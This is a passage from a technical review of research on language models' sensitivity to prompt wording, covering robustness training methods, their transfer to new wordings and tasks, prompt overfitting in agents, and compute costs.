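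A model's average score can stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions change, as the study's human check shows. Annotators graded one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. On 27% of the questions, correctness changed with at least one template. The share was 12% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, 32% on MATH and 48% on GPQA Diamond. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. Hua and colleagues read the high rate of full agreement as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But a user who asks once, in one wording, has about a one-in-four chance of asking one of the unstable questions. I don't consider that minimal, although most templates may still give the right answer.

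Rigid scoring also can't explain every earlier result. In Cao and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo compared whole responses, so rigid matching didn't cause the 45-point difference between the best and worst wordings. Sadrieh inspected replies by hand and found that the trained models consistently answered in the expected form. On the selected COPA items, they always named one of the two options, though sometimes the wrong one.

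### Ranking answers and writing them

Conventional marking can also make a model look too stable. Sadrieh argues that ranking a fixed list of answers hides sensitivity, because the right option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others. What the model would actually write can change a great deal in the meantime. Sadrieh and Štefánik report both kinds of score, from which one can work out the gap between the best and worst templates. These are the gaps after single-template training, in points out of 100:

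| Model | Ranking the options | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3 | 33.7 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 14.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.4 | 21.1 |

Three of the four models look far steadier when they only rank possible answers instead of writing their own. Seleznyov and colleagues also found that all eight of their models were steadier when ranking. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats averaged 16 points for written answers and 1.5 for ranked ones.

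Sadrieh attributes the small differences under ranking partly to a ceiling on capable models, but the scores don't fit that explanation. Qwen3-8B averaged about 50% when it ranked the options, while guessing would give roughly 42% on this mix of datasets. A model that scores close to chance has a small template gap, so for the Qwen models, ranking may hide weak performance as well as sensitivity.

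Ranking made Gemma look very unstable in Hua and colleagues' study but very stable in Seleznyov and colleagues', probably because the prompts differed. Seleznyov and colleagues included two worked examples, which show the model that a bare label comes next. Hua and colleagues varied the labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer, and a chat model that is about to write a full sentence may assign almost arbitrary probabilities to "A" and "B".

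Both studies of written answers scored them by comparing the text with a reference answer, without a judge. Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match after tidying the text. The other study used Rouge-L, which penalizes extra words. Under its usual formula, "It is January" scores 0.5 against the reference "January". Some of the sensitivity in the right-hand column could therefore come from changes in phrasing that left the answer the same. Having a judge mark the same written answers would show how much.

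### Larger models and ordinary tuning

If sensitivity fades as models improve, robustness training is a temporary fix. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that sensitivity does fade, from 50 open models. It measures how the words of a question jointly affect the answer, and whether those effects persist when the format changes.

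An interaction is the effect that a group of words has only when all of them are present. Let $v$ be the log-odds of the right answer when the model sees some words and the rest are masked. For the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, the basic form of the interaction is

$$I = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

If these values are 2.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the interaction is 1.5, so most of the effect comes from the combination. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs.

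Qin and colleagues rescale the interactions and keep those that are large in at least one of two formats. Their measure, interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS), is the average relative change from one format to the other:

$$\text{IPS} = \text{average of } \frac{|I_S - I'_S|}{\frac{1}{2}\big(|I_S| + |I'_S|\big)}$$

$I_S$ and $I'_S$ are the effects of the word group $S$ in the two formats. The average is over all such groups, format pairs and questions.

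Within each model series, larger models had lower IPS. Almost all instruction-tuned models also scored lower than their base versions. Worked examples helped too, and for most models the first example helped most. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were more sensitive than dense models, even with a similar number of active parameters. The main tests changed only letter case, separators and similar details, but the same patterns appeared with paraphrases and reordered instructions.

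Even the lower IPS scores are high. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and the 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. An effect that shrinks to a quarter of its size counts as 1.2, so even the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, changed a great deal internally. Most of the large interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. The improvements came mainly from interactions between a few words, while interactions between many words, which were the least stable, hardly improved.

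How much this matters to users is uncertain. Models with a lower IPS gave the same answer more often across formats, but the measure assigns the maximum value to any change of sign, so a shift from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as one from 0.9 to −0.9.

Measured by its outputs, a model can become more sensitive to prompt wording after tuning. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that single-template tuning widened the gap between the best and worst templates on three of four models. On Llama3.2-1B, the gap rose from 5.9 to 41.9 points, but the base model averaged only 5.1, so its gap was small because it did poorly on every template. Sun and colleagues' five models don't have this problem. They were already instruction-tuned and competent, and they still lost accuracy on new instructions.

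For size, the results depend on both the change to the prompt and the measure:

| Work | Change to the prompt | Measure | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | mainly format | internal effects | steadier within each series |
| Seleznyov and colleagues | format | template gap | much steadier at the largest sizes |
| Su and colleagues | separator between examples | template gap | no steadier at 70 billion than at 8 billion |
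| Sadrieh | human-written templates | local variance on solvable examples | best result under 0.03, against 0.06 for small models |
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | human-written templates | template gap | smaller for Llama, slightly larger for Qwen |
| Cao and colleagues | paraphrases | variation in win rate | slightly less steady |
| Sun and colleagues | new instructions | accuracy lost | no improvement up to 11 billion |

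In Sadrieh's comparison of two Qwen models, whether the larger one was more robust depended on the measure. It changed its answers to individual questions less often, but its template gap was no smaller because its remaining failures were concentrated in particular templates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the small models were fully fine-tuned and the large ones were trained with LoRA.

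Sadrieh quotes Cao and colleagues' standard deviation across wordings as 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The difference may partly be a floor effect, because the smaller model won less often overall and its win rate had less room to fall.

GPT-4.1 is the clearest sign that stability can improve without higher accuracy. On ten of Seleznyov and colleagues' tasks, it scored 62.4% with an average spread of 3.2 points, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 60.5% with a spread of 19. DeepSeek V3 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 (74.1%) but slightly less stable (a spread of 4.5). On individual tasks, the spreads of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 still reached 8 to 10 points. Both models date from spring 2025, and these tests changed only the prompt's format.

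## Whether robustness carries over to new wordings and new tasks

Developers can train a model on only a small sample of the wordings that users will type. Robustness training is therefore much more useful if it makes the model less sensitive to wording in general than if it helps only with prompts like those used in training. Many of the gains in earlier sections could reflect either effect, because the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts.

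### Four levels of transfer

Suppose a developer uses five templates to train a model to judge whether film reviews are positive. The easiest test uses new reviews in the same five templates. A harder test uses a new wording of the trained task, such as a sixth template. A still harder test uses a new kind of prompt change, such as typos when the training data contained only paraphrases. The hardest test uses a new task, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, which also requires new wordings.

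A model that has only learned how to respond to each of the five templates will do well on new reviews but may fail on the sixth template. The order of difficulty is only approximate, because a new task can closely resemble a trained one, and a hurried user's prompt for a trained task can differ more from the training prompts than a carefully written prompt for a new task.

The table below places the main methods on this scale, including the training on hard paraphrases that Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested on Qwen3-8B in *Hallucination-R1*. Every study in the table tested on new examples, so the columns start with new wordings. A dash means the main tests don't cover that level.

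| Work and method | Compared with | New wordings of a trained task | New kinds of change | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, PAFT | best single-prompt training | less than half the spread | – | – |
| Raj and colleagues, Chain of Guidance | plain fine-tuning | consistency up about 0.03 | – | – |
| Qiang and colleagues, PPCL | same data, no consistency term | 13 to 20 points more of the loss recovered | – | – |
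| Yan and colleagues, CoIN | same data, no contrastive term | accuracy up 1.5 to 1.9 points | up 3.0 to 4.4 points on damaged instructions | – |
| Fu and Barez, LAP | supervised fine-tuning | – | worst-case win rate on paraphrases up 0.5 to 4 points, possibly noise | – |
| Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, debiasing | uncorrected model | half to nearly all of the lost accuracy recovered in new formats | – | – |
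| Hejabi and colleagues, Flip-Flop Consistency | untrained model | F1 and agreement mostly up | – | F1 up in 74 of 80 combinations |
| Zhao and colleagues, consistency alignment | fine-tuning on paraphrases | – | – | agreement up 0.012 to 0.055 |
| Yu and colleagues, hard paraphrases | untrained model | all-paraphrase accuracy up 8 to 13 points | – | up 3 to 5 points on a second question set |

The table has few results for kinds of prompt change that were absent from training. CoIN is the clearest case, because its training data contained only reworded instructions. LAP trained on shifted hidden states rather than on reworded prompts. No method in the table was trained on typos or format changes and then tested on paraphrases. That test would be more useful than the reverse, because a short program can produce thousands of typos and formats that leave the question intact, whereas someone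 has to check paraphrases for changes in meaning.

Hejabi and colleagues report the strongest transfer to new tasks, but they compare their models with one that had no further training, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same data might have done as well. Also, in 23 of their 80 combinations, the training and test datasets belong to the same task, as when a model is trained on one round of ANLI and tested on another.

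### Hard paraphrases and a second question set

Yu and colleagues tested whether their model had adapted only to the style of one paraphraser. They trained it on short factual questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset, reworded by their own paraphraser. For the test, four different models each reworded every question eight times, and an automatic judge removed the rewordings that changed the meaning. The table shows all-paraphrase accuracy in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

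| Source of the test paraphrases | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| The paraphraser used for training | 6.1 → 16.9 | 3.8 → 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 6.1 → 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3 → 18.7 | 7.9 → 11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8 → 19.1 | 9.2 → 12.9 |

The gain was larger on DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases than on those from the paraphraser used in training, so familiarity with the training paraphraser's style doesn't explain it. The average gain on PopQA, which wasn't used for training, was about a third as large as on SimpleQuestions.

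Fine-tuning made the model's correct answers more consistent across paraphrases. Of the SimpleQuestions items that the model answered correctly under at least one of the training paraphraser's wordings, it answered 16% correctly under every wording before fine-tuning and 48% after. On PopQA, the corresponding share rose from 16% to 35%. These gains do not simply reflect added factual knowledge, because the share of questions answered correctly under at least one paraphrase fell on both sets, whichever model wrote the paraphrases.

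This is good evidence that robustness can extend to questions outside the training set, although PopQA also asks short factual questions and is more a new dataset than a new task. It is weaker evidence that hard paraphrases in particular are responsible, because the comparison lacks a model trained for the same number of steps on the same questions in their original wording or in ordinary paraphrases. Yu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

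### A controlled comparison on unseen tasks

Sadrieh provides the most direct test of whether robustness carries over to new tasks, because all the methods compared used the same training examples. The 48 training datasets cover question answering, summarization, sentiment, topics and paraphrase detection. The 11 test datasets cover different tasks: inference between sentences, word senses, pronouns, and choosing the likeliest cause or continuation. Sadrieh also tested the models on unseen examples from the training datasets, using the same templates as in training. For models trained on many templates, the study covers the easiest and hardest levels of transfer but not the two in between.

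Sadrieh uses PPCL to represent methods that reward agreement between answers and CoIN to represent methods that align hidden states. Both need templates with the same target text, so the correct answer can't be "yes" under one wording and "true" under another. To keep the comparison fair, Sadrieh restricted every method to the largest group of such templates in each dataset.

Plain training on many templates appears in three versions, which differ only in batch order:

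- Shuffled training mixes all examples and templates at random.
- One-at-a-time training fills each batch with a single template, as PAFT does.
- All-in-one training puts every wording of an example into the same batch, which PPCL and gradient merging also require.

The table shows the average Rouge-L score (out of 100) on the unseen tasks, followed by local variance on solvable examples. Higher scores and lower variances are better.

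| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B (LoRA) | Qwen3-8B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First template only | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 63.8 / 0.036 | 58.5 / 0.033 |
| Shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| One at a time | 54.0 / 0.115 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
| All in one | 50.4 / 0.119 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
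| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 / 0.063 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.6 / 0.033 |

Shuffled training, the simplest way to use many templates, scored highest on three of the four models. On the fourth, Llama3.2-1B, one-at-a-time training scored 1.8 points higher.

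Gradient merging roughly halved local variance on the two small, fully fine-tuned models. On Llama3.1-8B, Prompt-TIES had 23% less variance than all-in-one training without merging, but PPCL had even less. On Qwen3-8B, merging made almost no difference to variance. Merging also did little to protect against bad templates. On the small models, Prompt-TIES raised the worst-template score by only about one point compared with all-in-one training.

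PPCL's results depend on the model. Sadrieh writes that it had the highest score on every measure for Llama3.1-8B, but the thesis's table shows this only for the worst-template score (56.3) and local variance. On both Qwen models, PPCL did worse than training on the first template alone. On Llama3.2-1B, it nearly matched shuffled training in average score and had a much higher worst-template score (37.1 against 30.9).

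Comparing PPCL with all-in-one training, which uses the same batches, is a fairer test of PPCL's consistency term. PPCL scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on three models and lower only on Qwen3-0.6B, by 3.6 points. Part of the reason for PPCL's low scores is therefore the batches it needs. But the two methods also used different learning rates, except on Qwen3-8B, where the consistency term had little effect.

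### Accuracy transfers better than stability

The two sets of tests also show how much of the benefit of training on many templates carries over to new tasks. The next table compares shuffled training with the average of three models, each trained on one template. The trained-task columns use unseen examples formatted with the training templates.

| Model | Score gain, trained tasks | Score gain, new tasks | Change in local variance, trained tasks | Change in local variance, new tasks |
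|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 12.9 | 4.0 | −62% | −11% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.3 | 3.1 | −53% | −9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8.6 | 2.4 | −76% | −14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 6.3 | −31% | +3% |

On new tasks, the models kept between a quarter and two-thirds of the gain in score but lost most of the gain in stability. When the new tasks used only templates with the same target text, the change in variance ranged from a 28% decrease to an 18% increase.

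On the trained tasks, the comparison favours shuffled training because the tests use the templates it was trained on, while a single-template model was trained on only one of them. On new tasks, every template is new to every model. Sadrieh concludes that much of the advantage of training on many templates comes from having covered those used in the test. The scores also come from different kinds of task, and a point of Rouge-L on a summary is hard to compare with a point on a one-word answer. Even so, the difference in stability is too large to be explained by scoring alone.

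PAFT's published results don't cover new tasks, because each model was tested on the task it was trained on. The small spread that Wei and colleagues report is compatible with Sadrieh's figures for trained tasks, but it doesn't predict what would happen on other tasks.

Hejabi and colleagues' better results on other datasets don't contradict this, since their baseline is the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues offer the best evidence that something like a reward for agreement can add a benefit on new tasks, because they compared their second stage with fine-tuning on paraphrases, though that stage also involved more training.

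### How many templates, and which ones

To study the effect of the number of templates, Sadrieh trained the two small models on one, two or three templates per dataset, on the group of templates with a shared target (5.3 on average), and on all usable templates (6.3 on average). The table shows average and worst-template scores on the new tasks.

| Templates per dataset | Llama3.2-1B, average / worst | Qwen3-0.6B, average / worst |
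|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 / 27.4 | 52.1 / 37.9 |
| 2 | 52.7 / 32.6 | 53.2 / 37.9 |
| 3 | 49.1 / 26.9 | 53.8 / 39.2 |
| 5.3 | 52.2 / 30.9 | 54.8 / 44.1 |
| 6.3 | 54.1 / 37.5 | 54.9 / 45.2 |

Training on more templates generally helped, and for Qwen3-0.6B the worst-template score rose by more than the average. But adding a third template lowered Llama3.2-1B's score by 3.6 points, perhaps because that template is a poor one to train on. On the trained tasks, the second template helped far more than the third.

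Each model made one pass through every wording of every example, so the model with five templates per dataset trained for about five times as long as the model with one. Sadrieh reports that longer training brought no benefit in initial tests, but repeating one template five times would have been the proper control.

Training on one well-chosen template is no substitute for training on several. Sadrieh used the results of shuffled training to pick the best and the worst template for each dataset, then trained new models on each selection. On Llama3.2-1B, the best templates gave an average score of 44.9 and the worst gave 42.1, both below the 49.4 from randomly chosen templates. On Qwen3-0.6B, the worst templates gave a higher score than the best, 54.1 against 53.2. A template that a trained model does well on is evidently not always a good one to train on. PAFT's preprint reports a similar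 case on Winogrande, where training on the most accurate prompt gave poor results on other prompts.

Template rankings also transfer poorly between models. The two small models had the same best template on about 30% of datasets and the same worst template on about 43%. Picking templates at random would produce a match on about 18%, so the rankings are somewhat related, but not enough to use one model's ranking to guide another's training.

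Sadrieh attributes the differences between batch orders to a trade-off in which mixing templates within a batch helps a model generalize, but putting several wordings of one example together makes their gradients conflict. A simpler explanation for the weak results of all-in-one training is that each step draws on less varied data, since a batch of 256 holds only 32 different examples when each appears in eight wordings. Filling the batch with eight exact copies of each example would show how much of the shortfall comes from this.

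### Why the added losses fell short

Sadrieh traces the failures of PPCL and CoIN to different causes. PPCL trains the model to give similar answer probabilities under different wordings, but this agreement did not extend beyond the tasks it trained on. For Llama3.2-1B with PPCL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between wordings at the first answer token was 0.0242 on the trained tasks, the lowest of all methods. On the new tasks it was 0.0879, higher than with shuffled training (0.0837) or all-in-one training (0.0814).

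That diagnosis fits the Llama models but doesn't explain every result. The advantage on trained tasks was small because all-in-one training already reached 0.0257 without the extra term. On Qwen3-0.6B, PPCL's divergence was higher than that of all-in-one training even on the trained tasks, so the problem was present before transfer to new tasks. On Llama3.1-8B, PPCL was the most robust method, but its divergence on new tasks was again not the lowest, so its robustness must have come from something other than closer answer probabilities at the first token.

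CoIN's effect on hidden states at the last token of the answer carries over to new tasks. For Llama3.2-1B, the gap in similarity between equivalent and different prompts was 0.79 on trained tasks and 0.78 on new ones. But that token comes too late to help the model choose its answer. Moving the loss to the last token of the prompt changed the states there without improving robustness. The average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and by 4.4 on Qwen3-0.6B, and local variance stayed the same or rose slightly.

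Across methods, models with better-separated states at the end of the prompt tended to score higher, with an average rank correlation of 0.38 on new tasks, though this was calculated from seven methods per model. Good training may produce both the separation and the higher scores, without one causing the other. A result from Hejabi and colleagues is consistent with that explanation. Flip-Flop Consistency puts no loss on hidden states, yet the states of equivalent prompts just before the answer became more similar on ten of eleven datasets, by 0.04 on average.

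### How far to trust the comparison

Sadrieh's study is a master's thesis, which gets less outside scrutiny than a conference paper, and its design can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size. Sadrieh also applied LoRA to the output layer of one large model, Llama3.1-8B, but not the other, Qwen3-8B, and suggests that this explains Qwen3-8B's odd results. The later paper by Sadrieh and Štefánik reports an average of 66.8 for Qwen3-8B after training on many templates, compared with 59.9 in the thesis, so details of the setup evidently matter a good deal for this model.

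Sadrieh also chose the weight of PPCL's consistency term on Llama3.2-1B and used it for all four models, although Qiang and colleagues had tuned their weights for each dataset. Sadrieh did not search for a separate learning rate for gradient merging. This limited tuning could have made either method look worse than it is. The thesis also acknowledges that testing one method per class is too little to dismiss a whole class.

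Small differences in the main table deserve little weight. Each of the 11 test datasets counts equally in the average, so CB, COPA and WSC make up 27% of it although they contain only 260 of the 18,016 test questions. The significance tests resample questions, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

The halving of local variance is too large for these objections, but other figures in the thesis are hard to square with it. When the models rank a fixed list of answers instead of writing one, Prompt-TIES lowers local variance by only 11% on Llama3.2-1B and 2% on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with all-in-one training. The figures for Llama3.2-1B on trained tasks are stranger still:

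| Measure, Llama3.2-1B on trained tasks | All in one | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Worst template | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Best template | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| Divergence at the first answer token | 0.0257 | 0.0257 |
| Local variance | 0.0297 | 0.0152 |

The two models look almost identical on every measure except the one that merging is supposed to improve. Merging may make what a model writes after its first token more consistent, or it may change which examples are unstable in a way the other measures miss. The difference could also be a calculation error. Sadrieh has released the code and trained models, so another researcher could recompute the variance without more training.

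Whether large models are far steadier on individual questions depends on how their answers are scored. After shuffled training, local variance was 0.114 for Llama3.2-1B and 0.031 for Llama3.1-8B with written answers, but 0.165 and 0.154 with ranked answers.

### Prompt overfitting in agents

The tests so far require a single answer. An agent that acts in an environment reads a prompt at every step, so errors caused by wording can accumulate. If a task takes ten steps and all must be right, an agent that chooses correctly 98% of the time succeeds in 82% of attempts, while one that chooses correctly 90% of the time succeeds in 35%.

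Aissi and colleagues studied this in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in a paper published in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025. They define prompt overfitting by comparing the reward $R$ that a trained agent $\pi$ can expect under two ways of presenting the same information. An agent trained with formulation $P_i$ overfits if, for at least one other formulation $P_j$,

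$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi, P_i] > \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi, P_j]$$

by a significant margin. One bad formulation is enough, so the more formulations a researcher tries, the more likely an agent is to meet the definition.

The agents worked in two text environments. In BabyAI-Text, an agent moves through a grid to find objects, and in TWC-Medium it does household tasks that require common sense. At each step, the prompt lists the goal, the possible actions, the agent's inventory and what it observes. The agent then scores every action $a$ by its probability, adjusted for its length of $|a|$ tokens:

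$$\pi(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/|a|}}{\sum_{a'} p(a')^{1/|a'|}}$$

The four formulations used in training include format changes and a paraphrase. $P_0$ puts each piece of information on its own line, $P_1$ changes the order of the pieces, $P_2$ marks them with tags, and $P_3$ describes everything in ordinary prose. A fifth, $P_4$, is used only in testing and has new section names, a different order and an extra tag.

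Aissi and colleagues trained Flan-T5 models with 78 million and 780 million parameters and a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion, five times each. After training on the prompt formulation $P_0$ alone, both Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of household tasks presented that way, compared with at most 45% before training. Their success dropped markedly under other formulations, even though they only had to rank a given list of actions, a form of scoring that often makes models look more robust than they are.

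Their remedy applies a contrastive loss like CoIN's to different formulations of the same situation, while the reward still comes only from attempts with $P_0$. They report that this improved both the agents' success under other formulations and what they learned about the environment. However, the agent has already seen most of those formulations in training, because $P_1$ to $P_3$ also appear in the contrastive loss. Only $P_4$ tests a new wording, and a single prompt is weak evidence about wordings in general.

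The finding seems to conflict with Sadrieh's result that aligning states didn't help, but Sadrieh's models had already learned the right answer under several templates, whereas Aissi and colleagues' agents encountered other wordings only through the contrastive loss. The loss may therefore substitute for training on many wordings but add little to it. It is also limited in GPT-Neo because it acts on the state of the prompt's first token. GPT-Neo processes text from left to right, so that state can't depend on anything that follows. Flan-T5's encoder processes the whole prompt at once, so its first state can reflect all of it.

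### An experiment that would settle the dispute

None of these studies varies the kind of prompt change and the task independently while holding the amount of training fixed. An experiment could do this by training copies of one instruction-tuned model of about a billion parameters on paraphrases, format changes or typos, with the same examples and number of steps for each copy. For each kind of change, one copy would use the ordinary loss, another would add a consistency term to that loss, and a third would use gradient merging. A further copy would train for the same number of steps on only the original wording, repeated as needed.

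That makes ten settings. Running each three times with full fine-tuning and three times with LoRA would separate the effect of LoRA from that of size and show how much results vary between runs. Sadrieh needed six to ten GPU-hours for a small model. At that rate, the 60 runs would take 360 to 600 GPU-hours, at most a fifth of what the thesis used.

Every model would then face all three kinds of change, on trained tasks and on new ones. People who had not seen the training data should write the test paraphrases, and a judge should mark answers by meaning. The result of interest is how much of the gain survives:

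$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{gain in all-paraphrase accuracy on the new condition}}{\text{gain in all-paraphrase accuracy on the trained condition}}$$

Both gains are measured against the model trained on repeats of the original wording, and for typos and formats the same all-or-nothing score applies to the altered prompts. If transfer from typo training to paraphrases is close to 0, developers need separate data for each kind of change, whereas if it is close to 1, easily generated automatic changes would be enough. A consistency term or gradient merging would be worth using only if it produced a larger gain on new tasks than the ordinary loss does with the same wordings.

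## What the methods cost in compute, labels and accuracy

Training takes compute once, whereas asking a model the same question in five wordings takes extra compute for every prompt. Some methods also need thousands of correct answers, and most need access to the model's weights, which many commercial providers don't give.

### What each method needs

The table compares the main methods, with entries inferred from how each method works rather than measured. A training pass runs the model forward on one prompt and then backward to get a gradient. The counts are for one trip through the data.

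| Method | Right answers | Wordings | Weights changed | Training passes per example | Extra training memory | Passes per query | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAFT | yes | 10 to 400 prompts per task | LoRA | 1 | none | 1 | weights |
| Shuffled templates | yes | several per task | all or LoRA | 1 per wording | none | 1 | weights |
| Chain of Guidance | yes | 4 per question | all or LoRA | 5 | none | 1 | weights |
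| PPCL | yes | 1 or more per example | all or LoRA | 1 per wording | answer probabilities for every wording | 1 | weights |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | only to choose settings | several per task | LoRA | 1 per wording | answer probabilities for every wording | 1 | weights |
| CoIN | yes | at least 2 per example | all or LoRA | 1 per wording, plus negatives | hidden states | 1 | weights |
| LAP | yes | none | LoRA | 1, plus 1 per inner step | one shift per example | 1 | weights |
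| Prompt-TIES, Prompt-DARE | yes | several per example | all (little benefit with LoRA) | 1 per wording | one gradient per wording | 1 | weights |
| Input-dependent debiasing | only to check the result | automatic alterations | about 4,100 per answer | forward runs only | hidden states | 1 | weights |
| Batch calibration | none | none | none | none | none | 1, plus a batch average | answer probabilities |
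| Ensemble of five formats | none | 5 formats | none | none | none | 5 | probabilities, or answers for a vote |

Gradient merging needs the most memory. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a one-billion-parameter model takes 2 GB, so the gradients for eight wordings take 16 GB. For a fully fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters, they would take 128 GB, but each H100 GPU that Sadrieh used has only 80 GB. Sadrieh splits the gradients across GPUs and suggests that heavier trimming could avoid storing most of them.

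LAP requires fewer paraphrases but more computation. If a share $s$ of examples goes through an inner loop of $T$ steps, training takes an average of $1 + sT$ passes per example. With eight steps for half of the examples, the average is five passes, the same number Chain of Guidance requires for a question and its four paraphrases.

Actual compute figures are less common. Sadrieh used 3,000 GPU-hours for the whole study and reports six to ten hours per run, but that range covers all the multi-template methods together, so it doesn't show how much time merging adds. Zhou and colleagues describe debiasing as efficient but give no running time in their main text.

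Raj and colleagues break down what they paid to produce their two training sets and fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat on a rented A40, a cheaper GPU than the H100:

| Training set | Generating the data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $6.98 | $0.51 | $5.33 |
| Large | $136.43 | $7.26 | $16.84 |

Generating the paraphrases and answers with GPT-4 cost 14 times as much as LoRA training on the small set and 19 times as much on the large one. Generating fewer paraphrases would therefore cut this method's total cost much more than cheaper training would. Using two paraphrases per question instead of four lowered Llama 3's consistency after LoRA training from 0.305 to 0.282 on the large set, still well above the untuned model's 0.195.

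PAFT's data takes less work to produce because each prompt can be reused for every question in a task. Wei and colleagues used 400 training prompts but found that about ten good ones were enough in most cases. Longer training didn't help either. When each step used a new prompt, average accuracy was 87.07% after three passes through the data and 86.10% after six.

PAFT's shorter inference time might also save compute after training, but the reported timings look odd. The models trained on a single prompt took 4.30 to 4.75 hours to complete the evaluation, longer than the untuned model's 3.32 hours, although ordinary fine-tuning should shorten answers too. The experiments ran on four types of GPU, so some of the difference may come from hardware. Counting the tokens in each model's answers would settle this.

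### When training becomes cheaper than five wordings

An ensemble of five wordings runs the model four more times per prompt than a single query does. If training takes $T$ GPU-seconds and one query takes $q$ GPU-seconds, training becomes the cheaper option after

$$N = \frac{T}{4q}$$

prompts. None of the papers gives a price for both sides of this comparison, so the following estimate for an eight-billion-parameter model rests on assumptions:

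- Training takes four H100s for six to ten hours, as in Sadrieh's LoRA runs, or 24 to 40 GPU-hours.
- A query has 500 tokens, including the answer, and each token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter. That makes $2 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 500 = 8 \times 10^{12}$ operations.
- The GPU completes $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated maximum, so a query takes 0.02 seconds.
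- The rewordings come from fixed templates and cost nothing to write, and the training data already exists.

$$N = \frac{24 \times 3600}{4 \times 0.02} \approx 1.1 \text{ million} \qquad\text{to}\qquad N = \frac{40 \times 3600}{4 \times 0.02} = 1.8 \text{ million}$$

A service with 10,000 prompts a day would reach that number in three and a half to six months.

Counting passes instead of hours gives a similar answer. Sadrieh's 417,238 examples, in an average of 5.3 wordings each, make about 2.2 million training passes. With LoRA, a training pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward run, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. Training therefore takes about as much compute as 4.4 million forward runs, the same as running each of 1.1 million prompts four extra times. This assumes that the training examples are about as long as the prompts.

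The result depends most on the time per query. Models write answers one token at a time, which uses a GPU much less efficiently than reading a prompt does. If a query took 0.2 seconds, training would break even after 110,000 to 180,000 prompts. The number also falls if another model has to reword each user's prompt. It would halve if four rewordings took as much compute as four queries.

Sadrieh chose learning rates by testing six candidate values for 2,000 steps each. At 256 prompts per step, a full multi-template run has about 8,600 steps, so the six trials take 1.4 times as long as the run. Including the trials raises the break-even point to between 2.6 and 4.3 million prompts.

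For a developer who intends to fine-tune anyway, only the compute added by the extra wordings matters. That is about four-fifths of the run with Sadrieh's shuffled templates, but close to zero with PAFT, which shows each question once per pass whether there is one prompt or 400.

Debiasing makes up for its initial compute after far fewer prompts. Fitting it to format changes on one task takes only forward passes, on 100 clean prompts and 10,000 altered ones. Making four extra runs per prompt instead would use the same compute after about 2,500 prompts. The regression itself needs less than a twentieth of the arithmetic of a single 500-token query. But the correction works for only one task, so a developer with 50 tasks has to fit and check it 50 times.

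These calculations compare the compute used by methods that improve different things. In Seleznyov and colleagues' comparison, ensembles improved stability more than LoRA did, but LoRA improved accuracy far more. Batch calibration improved stability the most, so where it applies, it reduces the spread with less compute than running five wordings or training the model.

### How many altered prompts justify a correction

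Debiasing usually helps on altered prompts and often hurts on clean ones. Suppose that a share $p$ of incoming prompts is altered, and that the correction adds $g$ points of accuracy on those and removes $l$ points on the rest. It raises overall accuracy if

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

The next table applies this to the input-dependent correction on Task 065, the one about keeping a short story consistent.

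| Model and change | Clean prompts | Altered prompts | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | −1.9 | +16.9 | 10% |
| Qwen, format | −2.3 | +5.4 | 30% |
| Olmo, format | −9.6 | −1.3 | never |
| Llama, text | −9.5 | +12.6 | 43% |
| Qwen, text | −1.1 | +4.9 | 18% |
| Olmo, text | −12.9 | +5.7 | 69% |

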